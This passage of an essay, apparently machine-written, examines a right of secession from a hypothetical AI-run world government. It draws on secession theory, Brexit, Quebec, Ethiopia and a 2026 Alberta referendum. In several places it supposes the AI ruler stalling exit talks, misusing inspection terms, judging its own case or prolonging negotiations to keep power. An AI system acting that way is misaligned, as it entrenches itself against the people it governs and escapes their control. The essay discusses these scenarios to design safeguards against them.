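Sunstein thinks a constitution shouldn't include a right to secede, because unhappy regions would threaten to leave instead of persuading other citizens. If a world authority granted this right, a region with a lot of copper could announce a vote on independence whenever the AI was about to set taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sunstein still accepts secession as sometimes morally justified.

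Buchanan replies that a constitution can allow secession but make it difficult. He compares it to amending the United States Constitution, which requires supermajorities in Congress and among the states and has happened only 27 times. A supermajority and a waiting period could make secession similarly rare. These requirements work best against bluffs, though. Under a two-thirds rule, a region where 55% want to leave can't make a convincing threat, but one where 90% want to leave still can.

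Wellman thinks the same leverage would improve democracy. In the invented example, the region has one in 200 of the world's votes, so even an AI that had to win elections could neglect it with little risk of losing. If the region could leave, the AI would have a reason to listen. But the leverage would go mostly to regions that could manage on their own, and a poor region that depended on the AI for food would have very little. Both Sunstein's worry and Wellman's hope also assume that the ruler minds losing people. A region couldn't easily blackmail or influence an AI by threatening to leave if the AI didn't care whether it governed 8 billion people or 7.96 billion.

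The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Buchanan with another argument for an exit clause. When countries are considering a union and don't know how it will turn out, some may join only if they can leave later. This argument seems especially strong here because nobody has lived under a superintelligent government. If one in eight of the AI's opponents voted no only because the decision was permanent, an exit clause would have raised support for the AI from 60% to 65%. I think that gives the AI's supporters a good reason to want the clause.

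### Article 50, Quebec and Ethiopia

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements", so the EU sets no voting threshold. The EU must negotiate with the departing state. If they haven't agreed on terms two years after the state gives formal notice, its membership ends anyway, unless the state and all the other governments agree to an extension. In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave. Their government gave notice in March 2017 and, after three extensions, Britain left in January 2020.

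Frantziou's *Was Brexit a Form of Secession?* (2022) explains that the drafters of the EU's exit clause rejected proposals for conditions that would deter states from leaving, and for a detailed procedure that both sides would negotiate. Frantziou thinks this was a mistake. The EU promised to protect its citizens' rights but left Britain to decide how to hold the vote, and Britain could lawfully have left without an agreement. She would have liked the clause to set rules for the referendum, including votes for people who had used their right to move between Britain and the rest of the EU.

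Canada's constitution contains no rule on secession. The federal government asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could secede on its own, and in 1998 the Court answered that it could not. But the Court added that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave, on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. Frantziou explains that the negotiators would have to respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and minority rights.

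The Court set no waiting period and didn't say how large a clear majority is. The lack of a threshold matters because Quebec's 1995 referendum had split 49.4% for sovereignty and 50.6% against. In 2000, the Canadian Parliament passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a majority is clear enough. Quebec passed its own law the same year, declaring that 50% plus one vote is sufficient. If 52% of Quebecers voted to leave, that would be enough under Quebec's law, but the House of Commons could judge the majority unclear under the federal one.

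Ethiopia's 1995 constitution goes furthest on paper. Article 39 gives every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede. Two-thirds of the group's own legislature must approve, and the federal government must then hold a referendum within three years, which a simple majority of voters decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this procedure as two supermajorities and a waiting period, but Article 39 requires only one supermajority and sets no minimum wait. After a vote to secede, the government must hand over its powers, and the two sides divide their assets as the law prescribes. Article 39 doesn't make departure depend on a negotiated agreement.

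No group used Article 39 to leave Ethiopia in the constitution's first thirty years. Eritrea voted for independence in 1993, before the constitution existed. The article didn't guarantee peace either. From 2020 to 2022 the federal government fought a civil war against the leaders of Tigray, a region that could have invoked the article but never did.

So only Article 50 has led to a departure, and that can't be attributed to its wording alone, because Britain already had its own army, courts and tax office. The invented region would resemble Britain if it was a country until the founding vote and kept its institutions. If it was only a province, it would be more like Quebec, and somebody would have to work out how to separate things that had never been separate.

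### What happened in Alberta

On 19 October 2026, voters in Alberta, an oil-producing province in western Canada, chose between remaining in Canada and telling the provincial government to start the legal process for a second, binding referendum on independence. Lavallee-Koenig (2026), in *Alberta referendum official results*, reports that 1,556,316 people (74.9%) voted to remain and 520,233 (25.1%) voted for the second referendum, with a turnout of 70.4%. The result was much closer in some places, such as the district of Drayton Valley–Devon, where 45.2% voted for the second referendum.

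Part of this story supports Sunstein. According to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), the premier, Danielle Smith, opposed independence but called the referendum under pressure from separatists in her own party. After they lost heavily, one of their leaders, Keith Wilson, still used the result to bargain, saying it showed that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province "needs to be treated better". But the vote also showed that three-quarters of voters didn't support the threat, which probably made it less useful for bargaining.

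Smith then declared separation a dead issue for as long as she is premier (The Canadian Press, *Alberta’s Smith vows separation dead issue as long as she is premier*, 2026). The separatists haven't given up. Johnson (2026), in *Smith hopes to leave separatism behind as UCP meets after divisive referendum*, describes the governing party as openly divided, with one prominent member expelled, a year before a provincial election.

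The Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) describes a May poll of 800 Albertan adults, in which half found the referendum question confusing and 69% thought separatists would never accept a loss. An exit clause therefore needs a rule about how soon a region may vote again. Without one, the AI's opponents in the region could hold a vote every year until they won. A gap of ten years or so would give the losers another chance and everyone else some time to plan.

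### How large a majority?

Suppose the region's 28 million opponents all vote to leave and its 12 million supporters all vote to stay. A two-thirds rule requires 26.7 million votes, so the region may leave. A three-quarters rule requires 30 million, so it has to stay. The region and the AI are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the threshold that the constitution's drafters chose.

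Requiring a supermajority makes some sense, because leaving is hard to reverse and a country shouldn't change its government permanently over one bad month. But the founding vote was at least as hard to reverse, and the AI won it with 60%, which would have been too little to take office under the two-thirds rule. It seems unfair to let 60% of humanity bring a region in but not let 70% of the region take it out.

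Beran and Wellman require only a majority, and they would find a three-quarters rule hard to defend because it would let 12 million people keep 28 million under a ruler they had rejected. A lower supermajority might be easier to accept if it kept borders from moving back and forth. Under a two-thirds rule, the district that voted 75% for the AI could still return to it, but recursive secession would stop there because the town inside the district that voted 60% against the AI could not then leave.

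Buchanan could accept a high threshold, such as three-quarters of the vote, for a region that simply wants to leave. That threshold shouldn't apply to a region that the AI is abusing, for example by massacring its people, because on his theory the injustice gives them a right to secede.

The constitution also has to say whether the required percentage is of votes cast or of everyone entitled to vote. If turnout were 70.4%, as in Alberta, and 70% of those voters chose to leave, they would make up only 49% of the electorate. A rule that required a majority of the electorate would block the secession, and opponents of leaving could win by staying at home. It seems better to count the votes cast and set a separate minimum turnout low enough that a boycott is unlikely to decide the result.

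A residence requirement would deal with Buchanan's worry about people moving into a province to swing its vote. If only people who had lived in the region for five years could vote, a million opponents of the AI couldn't move there and vote to secede a month later. They could still do so after five years, but by then they would have a much better claim to a say in the region's future.

It would also help to hold two votes, one to open negotiations and another, perhaps two years later, on the actual terms. British voters decided in 2016 without knowing what leaving would involve. Some of the 28 million might change their minds when they saw the price of the AI's medicines, and it would be better for them to see it before the region left. The AI could offer terrible terms to persuade voters to stay, so the constitution should fix the most important terms in advance.

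### Dividing debts and resources

Suppose the world authority has borrowed 40 trillion dollars by the time the region leaves. Dividing the debt by population would give the region 0.5% of it, which is 200 billion dollars, or 5,000 dollars a person. If the region earns 2% of the world's income, dividing by income would give it 800 billion dollars, or 20,000 dollars a person. Neither method is obviously right. The region should probably take on any loan that paid for a power station there, however the rest of the debt is divided. The philosopher David Copp, another choice theorist, would have a seceding group repay the state for investments of this kind.

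Natural resources are harder, because nobody built them. If every person on Earth had an equal share, a region with half a percent of humanity and a tenth of the world's copper would be entitled to only a twentieth of that copper. If the mines earned 20 billion dollars a year, the region would keep one billion and owe the other 19 billion, or about 475 dollars a year for each of its 40 million people. It would have very little reason to keep the mines open, so a workable rule would have to let it keep more.

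The theories disagree about whether the departing region owes anything. The region could meet Beran's condition about resources by making a payment. Wellman's viability condition would require a payment only if the remainder couldn't function without one, and the remainder would still have nine-tenths of the world's copper. Weltman would probably ask for the most, since he allows secession only when it makes the world more just. Buchanan would presumably want a rich region to keep helping poorer ones for some time after a negotiated departure, since clinics on another continent may depend on its taxes and can't replace that money quickly.

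### The people who wanted to stay

Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, argues that choice theorists owe more to the losing side of a secession vote than they have noticed. People who lose an ordinary vote, such as one about taxes, usually have no claim to compensation. But choice theorists can't treat a vote on secession as an ordinary vote, because then the region would have no complaint when humanity outvoted it. Wellman says that stopping a group from governing itself disrespects its individual members. Lister points out that the unwilling minority in a new state also belonged to a group that could govern itself, the old state, until the secession took them out of it.

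Lister thinks choice theorists can't answer a minority that objects to joining the new state just by protecting its rights there, because they don't accept good treatment as an answer to secessionists either. He is tempted to call the theory inconsistent but decides that this is probably too strong. The new state can make up for the wrong by helping people who want to move, as long as they keep full rights if they stay. It might promise to buy their homes and businesses at pre-split prices if nobody else will. It doesn't have to make them as happy as they were before.

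The cost might be manageable. Suppose the district has gone back to the AI, leaving 10.5 million supporters in the region, and a tenth of them want to move. If each of those 1.05 million people has property worth 100,000 dollars, the region would need up to 105 billion dollars to buy it all. If it later resold everything for 20% less, it would lose about 21 billion dollars. The region might not have to buy much, because some of the AI's billions of opponents elsewhere would be looking for homes there. The offer would still help sellers in the first frightening months, when they might otherwise accept any price.

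Lister writes about ordinary states, so he doesn't discuss what his argument implies for a world authority. If ruling people against their will wrongs them, and help with moving is the remedy, then an AI that refuses to let the region go owes that help to the 28 million opponents. The AI can't provide it while it rules everywhere, but an independent region could offer its own unwilling minority a real alternative. To a choice theorist, this should count quite heavily in favour of letting the region leave. It wouldn't persuade Buchanan, who denies that ruling people without their consent wrongs them. Lister thinks, however, that remedial theories also need some plan for population transfers.

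A supporter's right to move shouldn't expire after the first year. A girl who is six when the region leaves has had no say, and she should be able to choose as an adult whether to stay. Beran's view of consent would require this, and an open border would have much the same effect.

The region as a whole might need the remainder's consent to rejoin. A country that leaves the EU and wants to return has to apply like any other, and every member must agree. Gauthier's insistence on willing partners would support a similar rule here, because the remainder doesn't have to take back a partner it no longer wants. With an unlimited right to return, the region could also stay out in good times, pay nothing towards the AI's defences, and rejoin on the day a plague appeared. The AI could reasonably ask for a waiting period or some back payment, but Buchanan's duty to protect everyone's basic rights would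 rule out making dying people wait.

### Inspecting laboratories

None of these theorists defends a right to secede whatever the consequences, so all of them could accept inspections of technology that might kill people across the border. But the inspections would be a condition of leaving, and if that condition were badly written, the AI could use it to take back most of what it had given up.

The agreement should therefore list the technologies it covers, such as machines that make long strands of DNA, and let inspectors visit only the places that use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in Japan without governing the country. The list will have to change as unforeseen dangers appear, but the AI shouldn't be able to change it alone. Otherwise it could add computers, which are used almost everywhere, and the region would lose its independence.

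### Who decides when the two sides disagree?

Critics of choice theories often object, on practical grounds, that nobody can make a new state keep up its payments once it is independent, and that no impartial body exists to judge each side's claims. Buchanan's theory also needs a judge, since somebody has to decide whether an injustice was serious enough to justify secession.

If the region stopped paying its share of the debt, the world authority could easily collect the money, but nobody could make the authority pay what it owed the region. To help with this, the authority should hand over the hospitals, the records and a stock of vaccines before the region pays anything, because the authority can always collect later and the region can't. When one side can't enforce an ordinary contract, the terms often protect it by making the other side go first.

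The second problem gets worse, because the AI would be judging a case to which it was a party. This hardly matters for questions anybody can check, such as whether 28 million is more than two-thirds of 40 million. It matters a great deal for a claim that independence would add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, because the AI might be the only one able to calculate that risk, and the result would give it a reason to refuse.

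A human court is the obvious remedy, and Canada's experience is fairly encouraging because it shows that a court can rule against the government that appointed it. The federal government appoints the Supreme Court's judges and wrote the questions in the Quebec case, and Quebec's government refused to take part. The Court still told the federal government that it would have to negotiate after a clear vote to secede. But the judges left politicians to decide how large a clear majority must be, and the House of Commons then gave itself that job. A court for the region and the AI would have to set the threshold itself or find it in the constitution.

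Choosing the judges would be difficult, because everyone outside the region would live under the AI. Half could come from places that voted for the AI and half from places that voted against it. They would still have trouble following the AI's evidence, which is Rost's worry about any human check on a superintelligence. They could ask separately built AI systems to look for mistakes, if the authority allowed such systems to exist. Only the AI's police could enforce their rulings. The rulings would be most useful if people could still vote the AI out, because a ruling that it had cheated could then lose it votes.

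Automatic rules would leave less for the judges to do. Under Article 50, nobody has to decide whether a departing state negotiated in good faith, because it leaves after two years with or without a deal. The region should want a similar default, or the AI could keep it in by never agreeing to terms. A deadline doesn't help if nothing happens when it is missed. In 2018 the Sidama people asked for a state of their own inside Ethiopia, a much smaller demand than secession. The constitution gave the government a year to hold a referendum, and the government took about sixteen months.

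### A mandate that runs out

Forethought recommends that a multinational AGI project start under an interim arrangement, which suggests another remedy, a time limit on the AI's authority. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better later, after more thought and with advanced AI to help them. The model is Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973.

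A time limit on the authority of the AI in the example would have one large advantage over a court, which is that the region wouldn't have to prove anything. After twenty years, say, the AI's authority would end unless people renewed it, so the AI would have to make the case for itself again. Beran would like this, because many of the voters would have had no say the first time.

But Intelsat's members could refuse to sign the new agreement, and some could have launched satellites of their own. That gave even the United States, which dominated the organisation at first, a reason to compromise. A superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't have that reason, so it would matter a great deal what happens if the talks fail. If the old arrangement continues until everyone agrees on a new one, the AI can keep its power by prolonging the talks indefinitely. If its authority ends on a fixed date, it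 has to offer terms that people will accept, although they might accept almost anything if the hospitals would otherwise close the next day.

How the votes on renewal are counted matters even more to the region, because the rest of humanity could outvote it again in a single worldwide vote. The region could leave only if its own votes decided whether the mandate continued there. It would also need a parliament, courts and hospitals that could take over on the day the mandate ended, and it would have to keep them working for the whole twenty years, even though the AI would probably do most of their jobs better.
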